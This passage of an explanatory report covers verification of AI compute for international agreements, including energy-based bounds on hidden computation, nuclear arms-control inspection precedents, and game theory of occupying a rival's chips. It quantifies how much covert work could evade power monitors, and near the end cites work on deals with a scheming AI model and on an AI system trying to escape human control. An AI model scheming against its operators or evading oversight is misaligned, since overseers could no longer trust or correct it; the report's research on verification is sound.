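Kimpson did not test large models, several GPUs on one sensor, or a service offering many models, where each model would need its own recordings. None of the disguises was designed to beat this monitor, and he left out the one that had reduced detection most in earlier studies. He measured the 99.9 per cent figure while still developing the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the continuous monitor's results come from the separate test day.

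### How much work a power meter can miss

A verifier could try to avoid recordings by measuring the total energy a chip uses, since every operation takes some energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, calculates how much hidden computing could go undetected even with a perfect meter, assuming the declared work really ran.

This is difficult because operations don't all take the same energy. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, a 32-bit operation on awkward numbers took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an 8-bit operation on zeros took 0.8. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation may take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers make more of the chip's transistors switch than others.

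To avoid false alarms, the verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could produce, up to the most expensive case. A dishonest prover does its declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. Let D be the number of declared operations, e₁ and e₀ the highest and lowest energy that each might take, and c the lowest energy of a hidden operation. The chip also uses energy when it isn't computing, and S is the uncertainty in that overhead. The most hidden operations the energy reading allows is then:

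N = (D × (e₁ − e₀) + S) / c

This is the amount of declared work times the uncertainty in the energy used per unit of that work, plus some slack from the overhead, all divided by the lowest energy used per unit of hidden work.

Suppose an A100 can do 100 units of 16-bit work in an hour and the prover declares 42. Of the hidden operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, an 8-bit multiplication of zeros added the least energy, 0.51 picojoules. The energy of the declared work is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules per operation, which is enough to hide 42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or about 90 units. The overhead is uncertain by 41 watts, enough to hide another 26. The prover can therefore hide up to 116 units, more than the chip's 16-bit capacity.

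The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work occupies at least 42 per cent of the hour, leaving at most 58 per cent free. Since an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, that is enough time for 116 units. The energy and time limits give the same answer here, which makes this the worst case. Declaring less work would leave the prover less spare energy, and declaring more would leave it less time. At 100 declared units, nothing else would fit, which is what filler tasks are meant to achieve.

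The bound of 116 per cent is pessimistic because it assumes the prover has every advantage at once. To see how much a prover could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy. One did only the declared 16-bit work, on numbers that take more energy to process. The other did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy, and used the energy it saved for hidden 8-bit work. The second program hid up to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The most a prover could hide from the meter on this chip is therefore between 41 and 116 per cent.

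The bound falls if the verifier knows more or can make assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit format | 116% |
| The verifier re-executes the declared work and measures its energy use, at a known clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden work resembles one of two tested pieces of a real language model | 7.1% |
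| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 5.9% |

The third condition matters so much because useful work takes more energy than multiplying zeros. In the two tested pieces of a language model, each operation took at least 2.5 picojoules, about five times as much as when multiplying zeros. But a prover might find other useful work that takes less energy per operation.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A chip running at a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, so each operation takes more energy. If the verifier doesn't know the prover's clock speed, re-executing the work hardly helps, and the bound stays at about 100 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for a verifier to check the clock speed today. They also assume that the same work uses closely matching amounts of energy on the verifier's chips and the prover's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed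 to within 2 or 3 per cent, but nobody has checked this across different kinds of chip.

Even 5.9 per cent would be a lot for a large cluster. If it applied to the 10,000 H100s in the example, the prover could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month and pass the limit of 10²⁵ in under seven months. The real figure for a data centre may be higher, because the measurements come from energy counters built into individual chips. An outside meter would also pick up power conversion and cooling, which would add uncertainty. It is still an open question how to calculate the bound for a whole facility, where the prover can divide the work among many chips as it likes.

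### Why both results can be right

The supply-current study reports that electrical measurements catch nearly all hidden training, while the power-draw paper reports that they might miss more than a whole chip's worth of work. Kimpson worked on both, and the results don't conflict, because the two papers measure different things. The power-draw paper reduces an hour's activity to its total energy and calculates how many operations that energy could have powered. The supply-current study uses a sensor that doesn't register steady current, so it couldn't measure how much computing the chip did. The sensor detects the rhythm of the work, which differs between training and answering questions even when the two use the same energy.

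The papers also assume different opponents. The 116 per cent figure allows for anything a prover might do within the measured ranges, including combinations that may be impossible in practice. The 99.9 per cent figure is the detection rate for five particular disguises on one chip, compared with an honest recording. A state with time to experiment could look for a sixth, such as hidden work that matches the declared program's energy use and rhythm, and neither paper tests this. The high detection rate is therefore good evidence that patterns in the electric current contain useful information, but weak evidence that they would catch a determined state.

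In compute accounting, the pattern of electrical current could help the verifier decide which chip-hours to credit to declared work, and the energy total could put an upper bound on how much extra work the prover did in those hours. Both uses require the verifier to already know the declared work well, either from a recording or from re-execution.

More sensors might reduce that dependence. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing an antenna beside the rack, because a circuit gives off radio waves at its clock frequency. If the verifier could read the clock speed this way, it could work out the voltage and remove one of the main uncertainties in how much energy the computation needs. They have not yet measured how far this would lower the bound.

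## What arms-control inspection teaches

Compute accounts always leave some chip-hours unexplained, and nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian uranium or plutonium to weapons. For each plant, its inspectors draw up a balance and calculate the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

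If a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 560, it has 40 kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF).

In plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA judges a loss against the *significant quantity*, roughly what a state would need to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go into a bomb with little further processing, the agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month.

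For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the agency expects the material balance to have a standard error of about 1 per cent of the plutonium processed. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract about 8 tonnes a year, so the error on an annual balance would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a diversion, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms. More frequent balances help, but the agency also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors on site.

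A large MUF can also have an innocent cause. In 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, had a discrepancy of about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities. Most of it was dust inside the sealed boxes where the plant handled the material, and the operator spent about two years recovering enough of it to resolve the discrepancy.

### Inspecting missiles by quota

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival and named the site only after landing. The host country then had nine hours to take them there.

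Inspectors also lived beside the gate of one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and brought an X-ray machine to examine missiles inside their canisters. In March 1990, while the two governments were still arguing about how to operate the machine, the plant shipped several missiles without letting the inspectors X-ray them. The governments eventually settled the argument with detailed operating rules.

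This *portal monitoring* resembles the network taps described earlier, because the verifier checks what passes through the gate and can ignore most of what happens inside. But a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, whereas a computation can finish inside the building.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads from 2018 and allowed 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. An audit of computing records follows the same order, since the prover commits to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check. If a tenth of the missiles had carried extra warheads,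 ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

None of these treaties is still in force. START expired in 2009, and the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*, the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump declined a Russian proposal to respect its main limits for another year. The inspection methods had worked well for years, but they couldn't keep the treaties in force once relations between the governments broke down.

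### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to establish whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium, which meant reconstructing what a pilot enrichment plant had produced since the 1970s. Inspectors had the plant's operating records and could interview its staff. They could also measure the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind, in much larger amounts than the enriched product.

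The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. South Africa let the inspectors investigate it and invited them to visit any site, within reason. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainties. This did not prove that no uranium was missing, but other governments accepted it.

Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after the Gulf War of 1991. It secretly destroyed many of them that summer, without inspectors present, and kept poor records. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief United Nations inspector, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, although Iraq had declared 19,500. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which Blix had to treat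 as unaccounted for.

This discrepancy is an example of material unaccounted for (MUF), and it could have come from bad bookkeeping or hidden bombs. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq two months later. The American-led search that followed found some old chemical shells but no stockpile.

Iraq made its compliance impossible to prove by destroying its weapons unobserved. A state that scraps chips or deletes a forbidden model without witnesses would create the same problem. The quality of the evidence was only part of the difference between Iraq and South Africa. South Africa's government had changed its policy openly and wanted other countries to believe it, while Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so Iraq's later denials had little credibility.

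### Settling disputes before they arise

More evidence doesn't always settle an argument. In 2001 Iraq tried to import tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy looked at the same tubes and thought they were for artillery rockets. The IAEA sided with the rocket explanation before the invasion, but that didn't end the dispute.

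Governments also disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have required inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

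Opponents of a ban could also point to a real way to cheat, which was to explode the bomb in a cavity large enough to muffle the seismic signal. Nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of discovery. Daley expects similar arguments about computing, with some objections exposing real defects and others meant to stop an agreement.

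An agreement on computing therefore needs a dispute procedure before the first anomaly appears, while neither side knows which one the rules will favour. The parties have to decide what size of undeclared run the verifier must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. They also have to decide how to add up runs spread over several sites, and when more efficient training has made the size threshold obsolete.

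An inspection agreement also needs rules for anomalies, such as a record that fails re-execution. The prover might have to preserve the relevant chips and logs and explain the failure within a fixed number of days. The rules should state how many unexplained failures are tolerable, what further access the verifier gets, and who judges the explanation. Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel for sensitive technical questions and penalties that escalate from closer inspection to loss of market access.

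Voting rules also affect whether an inspection happens. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's own council. An evenly split council would therefore block an inspection under the second treaty but not under the first.

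### Access that helps an enemy

Generous inspection rights would prevent many disputes, but states rarely grant them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this mainly to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that might respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. They first consider a deal without inspections, in which the second state relies on spies and satellites. The deal can hold only if:

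δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces a new weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the work if it doesn't produce one. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the work. δ, which is less than 1, discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. This condition is close to the one for deterring a covert adversary.

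Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 2 and k is 0.1. The chance of detection then has to be at least 5 per cent if G is 4, and at least 27 per cent if G is 8. So a weapon that would give a larger advantage needs much better monitoring, which may require inspections. But inspections can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If the access needed to detect cheating gives that state too large an advantage, it will break the deal to exploit that advantage, and no level of access is acceptable to both sides.

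Two of the model's assumptions matter for computing. The first is that everyone can see a finished weapon, which is why λ appears on the left side. A state could keep a finished AI model secret, which would make the condition harder to meet. The second is that inspections can miss cheating but never raise false alarms, so the model doesn't cover disputes like the one over the tubes.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's three historical cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The belief had some basis, since American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

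Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections as assurance about Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher puts more weight on domestic politics, where opponents of an agreement can always demand more verification. Coe and Vaynman reply that these demands are hard to satisfy only because the access required is dangerous. Daley thinks the two problems make each other worse, because a state that fears spying restricts access, and opponents in the other state use the added uncertainty to demand more access.

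Computing could make this worse. Even summary reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, especially if an analyst combines the reports with satellite images and hiring records. Better AI would let analysts extract more from the same reports, including old ones. A state deciding what to disclose therefore has to consider what a rival could infer from the data years later.

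### Testing a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors faced an acute version of this trade-off when they considered how to check that an object awaiting dismantlement was a real warhead. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. From the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on *information barriers*. In these systems, the detector sits in a closed box with a computer that analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light. Green might mean the object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

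Both sides have to trust the box. If the host built it, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green. If the inspector built it, the host may suspect that it stores or transmits the measurements. The inspector can't take the box home after the test to examine it, because it has handled secret data. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

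In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Nobody in 1975 could have planted a trap in it for a warhead inspection forty years later, and its few thousand transistors are few enough for both sides to examine.

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test in *Nature* that needs no information barrier, because the measurement itself contains no secrets. It works like this:

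1. The inspector picks a warhead from a deployed missile as a reference. It is probably genuine, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes.
2. The host privately prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors, giving each detector a hidden starting count. The host chooses the count so that, once the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead are added, every detector should show the same total.
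3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object being tested.
4. A neutron beam passes through each object, and the inspector reads the totals.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host gives that detector a starting count of about 2,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees about 5,000 on every detector, with random variation of about 70 either way, and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 3,400 neutrons through, the total is 5,400, far outside the normal variation.

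The host could choose starting counts for the detectors that make a fake look right, but the inspector might then put those detectors behind the reference, where the totals would be wrong. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each test, and about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping it in ten tests in a row.

The proposed detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They need no electronics to make or store the measurement, so there is no computer to sabotage. The 2014 paper relied on simulations. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes, but not on warheads. The test can prove what this report calls a positive claim if the reference is genuine, but it cannot prove the negative claim because it cannot detect warheads hidden elsewhere.

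A verifier of computing can borrow arms control's method of choosing at random between identical devices. The simple optical splitters in the network-tap design already limit how much electronics each side must trust. But the verifier can't avoid electronics altogether, because the computer being checked is electronic. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, more than ten million times as many as a 6502 processor.

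### How far the analogy holds

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. They are separate objects, so counting them avoids the measurement error that occurs at a reprocessing plant, and only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Under the INF Treaty, both sides began by declaring where their missiles were, and each could check much of the other's list against years of its own intelligence. By contrast, Epoch AI could link only 15 per cent of frontier AI chips to a building.

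Past computing is much harder to reconstruct than past enrichment. In 1993 Steve Fetter showed that inspectors could estimate how much plutonium a reactor had ever made by measuring trace elements in its graphite. A chip that was used to train a forbidden model last year carries no comparable trace of that training. The evidence has to come from records made at the time, such as snapshots of memory or hashes of network traffic, so a reconstruction like the one in South Africa would be impossible for any period before monitoring began.

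People remember what they worked on, so Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Three informants in a case against Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

Inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching its destruction, but they can't know whether a deleted model was the last copy. Early detection therefore matters more for AI, because once a state has trained and copied a forbidden model, inspectors are too late to prevent the violation. The IAEA's one-month detection target would often be too slow. A training run that takes a month on 3,800 H100s would take about three days on 38,000, if it ran as efficiently.

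The same machine can also serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. Daley cites a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres lie in between, since they are large and visible but do many kinds of work. An X-ray at Votkinsk could distinguish the permitted missile from the banned one, but a permitted training run may differ from a banned one only in its length.

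The dangerous amount of computing also keeps changing. The significant quantity for plutonium has been eight kilograms for decades, while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. Models can gain abilities without a new training run by doing more computation when they answer questions.

Computing's clearest advantage over arms control is in sampling. New START allowed 18 visits a year, while a verifier could check thousands of computing records a day without anyone travelling. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide most of what those checks would otherwise reveal.

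*Verification for International AI Governance* finds the precedents encouraging. It judges that AI agreements similar to past agreements on comparably sensitive technologies would be about as verifiable, and notes that cryptography already supports verification across the internet. It also quotes US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told the Senate in 1988 that verification of the INF Treaty would never be 100 per cent certain but would be good enough.

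Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes a similar view. Its precedents are Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the comparison, but both examples show that rivals can develop verification methods.

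Daley accepts the analogy for verification methods but not for strategy. Nuclear rivals could accept limits partly because each could destroy the other whatever happened. A state that expects an AI lead to become permanent has no such reason for restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G could be enormous. He also warns that AI is changing too quickly to allow the two decades that an international group of scientists spent developing and testing methods for the nuclear test ban.

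The encouraging view is convincing about measurement, especially for chips that states track from the factory. It is much less convincing about political conditions, because arms control succeeded mostly where inspections were unnecessary or relatively harmless, whereas checking AI training would mean inspecting some of the most valuable facilities that either country has.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

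As of early December 2026, no published agreement between states appears to require anyone to verify how computers are used. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training, but it remains a proposal.

Interest in international agreements on AI grew during 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favoured a deal with verification, like those on nuclear arms. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic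 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had already warned that such talks would be vulnerable to disagreements over access and verification.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, American officials said the two had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries had also discussed a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but shortly before the meeting it was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

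The accord in that headline commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA describes no provision for checking what their computers run. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported new US restrictions on 16 November that also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing.

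Technical pilots exist, but they don't oblige any state or AI company to submit to verification. Amodo is building one that combines network taps with the re-execution method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These descriptions come from the developers.

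Researchers from China and the West are also working together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses approaches based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and says that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research and testing. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (nacicankaya) describes technical demonstrations as still at an early stage and short of talent and funding.

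In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, thinks a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work.

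## Why a party would agree to have its machines fully occupied

No government has yet agreed to let a rival check its computing, and letting its machines be filled with a rival's tasks would be a much bigger concession. While those tasks run, a state has no spare processors for tracing an intruder in its networks or analysing new intelligence. In Kenny's thread, the respondent who proposed using up spare computing agreed that it would leave the other party vulnerable.

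A party gains from such an agreement only if:

V > C + aD + E

V is the value of what the party gets, such as the rival's restraint, compared with having no agreement. C is the value of the work its machines would otherwise have done. D is the extra damage somebody could do by exploiting the party's weakness while its machines are busy, and a is the chance that somebody does exploit it. E is the value of the secrets that the checks expose, a loss that Coe and Vaynman emphasise in arms control.

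D covers only damage that free computers would have prevented, since a state whose processors are busy still has its army. The state can also keep some of its computer defences running by including them in the declared program. This reduces D but increases E, because the verifier may learn how those defences work.

### A case in which a party refuses

Suppose a state has 10,000 H100s and its declared work takes 60 per cent of their capacity. A rival asks to fill the other 40 per cent for 30 days. This uses 2.88 million chip-hours, worth about $6 million at an assumed $2 each. Suppose also that the state faces a 3 per cent chance of an attack that does $1 billion of extra damage, an expected loss of $30 million, and that the checks expose secrets worth $4 million. The total cost is $40 million, so the state refuses if the agreement is worth only $20 million to it. It would refuse even if the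 lost work were worth nothing, because the expected loss from an attack alone exceeds the agreement's value.

Different terms can change the decision. These amounts are invented too, and are in millions of dollars:

| Terms | Gain | Lost work | Risk of attack | Secrets | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, one side only | 20 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 | refuse |
| Both sides at once, cutting the chance of attack to 0.5% | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | accept |
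| 3 days, with the same gain | 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 7.6 | accept |
| 3 days, with a tenth of the gain | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 7.6 | refuse |
| An ally's protection, cutting the damage to $300 million | 20 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 19 | accept |
| A payment of $25 million from the rival | 45 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 | accept |

### Occupying both sides at once

Filling both sides' machines together helps most if the rival is the most likely attacker and would need its own computers for the attack, but it doesn't protect against a third state. The two sides also have to start together, because whoever goes first is exposed until the other follows. They could increase the filler in ten equal steps, taking each step only after both have passed the checks for the previous one, so that neither is ever more than one step ahead.

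If two sides each have the same percentage of their capacity free, the side with more chips still has more free capacity. In the earlier worked example, small errors left 13 per cent of the prover's capacity free. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to 13,000 chips, which is more than the entire fleet of a rival with 10,000.

Some opponents expect only their own side to comply. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. On this view, the rule of law would keep Americans more or less compliant, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China broke the rules. The paper compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. A state that believes this will think it is being offered the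 first row of the table, whatever the agreement promises. The argument is a good reason to reject a deal that each country enforces only at home. It is a weaker reason to reject one in which each side checks the other's answers as they arrive, although these checks don't cover undeclared machines.

### Short periods and a right to stop

The respondent in the thread expected equals to accept full occupation only briefly, if at all. As the two three-day rows show, the usefulness of a short test depends on its purpose. It is attractive if those three days are worth nearly as much as the whole month, as they might be while leaders are meeting. It does little to enforce a year-long ban on training, because the prover can train on the other 362 days.

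An agreement could also let the prover stop the filler in an emergency. A processor can switch tasks almost at once, so the prover would be exposed only until it noticed the attack. The verifier would see the answers stop and know that it no longer had assurance. The prover might invent emergencies, so the agreement would have to limit the number of stops and require the prover to explain each one or wipe the machines' memory afterwards. The verifier would lose little assurance if the prover seldom stopped the filler. The right to stop helps the prover less during a memory wipe, because the prover has to reload its software before the machines are useful again.

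### Part of the fleet at a time

A cautious state might offer to have only a quarter of its fleet filled at a time. It would lose a quarter as much work as if the whole fleet were filled and keep three-quarters of its spare capacity for emergencies, but a hidden program could also run on that spare capacity.

In the example, the fleet's spare capacity is equivalent to 4,000 chips. By the earlier estimate, a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 3,800 H100s a month, so 4,000 could finish it in about 28 days. If the verifier always keeps a quarter of the spare capacity filled, the run has the equivalent of 3,000 chips and takes 38 days, only about ten days longer.

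Choosing the quarter at random wouldn't help much, because the hidden program can move to other machines. The 1.1 terabytes of data needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model would cross a 400-gigabit link in 22 seconds. For the same reason, the prover has to wipe all linked machines at once. The verifier could ask the prover to disconnect each group before filling it, but this would interrupt any declared work that the groups share, and the other groups would still have spare capacity.

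### Protection and payment

An ally's protection can reduce the chance of an attack or the damage from one. The ally has to be able to act while the state's own machines are busy, so it can't take part in the same test.

Payment can produce a deal whenever the assurance is worth more to the verifier than it costs the prover. In the example, the rival has to pay more than $20 million. But a rival that planned to attack would also be happy to pay, so a generous offer might make the state more suspicious. If the state doubled its estimate of the chance of attack to 6 per cent, its total cost would rise to $70 million, and a payment of $25 million would no longer be enough.

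No payment is enough if the possible loss is unlimited. In Kenny's thread, one participant discussing superintelligent AI systems thought a party that wrongly trusted another might be eliminated. If so, the terms have to make an attack less likely, because a party that was eliminated couldn't use the compensation.

Payment is also hard to time, because the prover may cheat once it has the money, and the verifier may refuse to pay if payment is due only at the end. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a solution for a company bargaining with an AI model that may be working against it. The company sets aside a donation for a foundation that serves the model's interests. The model can spend some of the money when the company can partly confirm that the model is keeping its side of the deal, but most stays in escrow until people can judge the model's conduct in retrospect.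 Two states could use the same arrangement if they found somebody they both trusted to hold the money.

### Fines and rewards

*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) studies how a "boss" can combine payments with penalties when she sends work to contractors she doesn't trust. One of its examples is SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Somebody released a modified version of the SETI@home program that did no computing and returned bogus results.

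The boss pays a reward r for each job and charges a fine f for each false answer she detects. An honest contractor earns r minus the cost of the work, so it refuses the job if r is below that cost. If the boss catches a false answer with probability p, a contractor that returns one without doing any work expects to earn:

r(1 − p) − fp

This is zero or less if:

f / r ≥ (1 − p) / p

If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the fine only has to equal the reward, but at 10 per cent it has to be nine times the reward. The boss hires only contractors with enough credit to pay the fine, so large fines keep some honest contractors out.

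In the simplest case, a dishonest contractor only wants to be paid without doing the work. A state might want a secretly trained model, which could be worth far more than the reward. If the state keeps the model even when the verifier catches it, the earlier condition for deterring a covert adversary becomes, with G as the model's value:

p(r + f) > G

If G is $1 billion, r is $25 million and p is 95 per cent, the state has to deposit about $1.03 billion.

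A deposit that large makes false alarms expensive. If an honest state has a 1 per cent chance of losing the deposit, its expected loss is about $10 million. Added to the $15 million cost of occupying both sides at once, this brings the total to about $25 million. The state would then refuse terms it would otherwise have accepted, so a deterrent fine is practical only if honest provers almost never fail the checks.

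Belenkiy and colleagues also consider malicious contractors, who are willing to lose money to cause damage. These contractors must do enough honest work to pay their fines. If the boss catches half of a contractor's false answers and the fine is ten times the reward, the contractor can cheat on at most 18 per cent of its jobs. That rate may be tolerable in a project with millions of small jobs, but a state may need to cheat only once.

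The boss can also give two contractors the same job and check the answer only if they disagree. Both could return the same false answer, so she offers a bounty to an honest contractor who exposes a dishonest one. A verifier doesn't need a second contractor for filler tasks, because they are easy to check. It could still offer the prover's employees a bounty for revealing undeclared machines.

### When the stronger side imposes the task

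So far the state has been free to refuse, but a feudal lord can keep his vassals busy without their consent. Suppose the rival in the example threatens the state with sanctions that would cost it $30 million. Accepting the original terms is now worth $50 million to the state, counting the $20 million gain and the avoided sanctions. The cost is still $40 million, so the state accepts, but it ends up $20 million worse off than if the rival had never made the demand. This is coercion, because a party that agrees freely expects to end up better off than if nobody had asked.

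Coercion also makes verification harder, because a coerced party has a strong motive to look for hidden capacity and to stop cooperating when the threat weakens. The law professor Peter Salib describes an extreme version in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). If the law treats AI systems as property with no entitlements, an AI system that pursues its own goals can expect to achieve almost none of them by obeying, and humans would switch it off if they caught it trying to escape. Salib thinks each side's best strategy might then be to act against the other as decisively as possible. A vassal that gains nothing from obedience is in a similar position, so the lord has a reason to offer it something worth keeping.

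The weaker party can credibly promise things that the stronger one can observe or seize. It can keep answering the puzzles, admit inspectors and leave a deposit. Its promises about what it will do after the filler stops are much less credible.

The vassal should make its demands before the filler starts, while it still has the computing power to resist. It might ask for money in escrow, a fixed end date, or the right to inspect the lord's machines. The promise of protection from the original feudal example is worth little if the lord is the most likely attacker, so the vassal needs a guarantor that the lord can't overrule, or something valuable that the lord would forfeit by attacking.

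In another example from the thread, two governments exchange hostages in a neutral country, and each brings extra hostages whom it threatens to shoot if the exchange goes wrong. Another participant pointed out that the extra hostages change what each side gains by cheating without proving anybody's intentions, and that this may take less effort than developing proofs.

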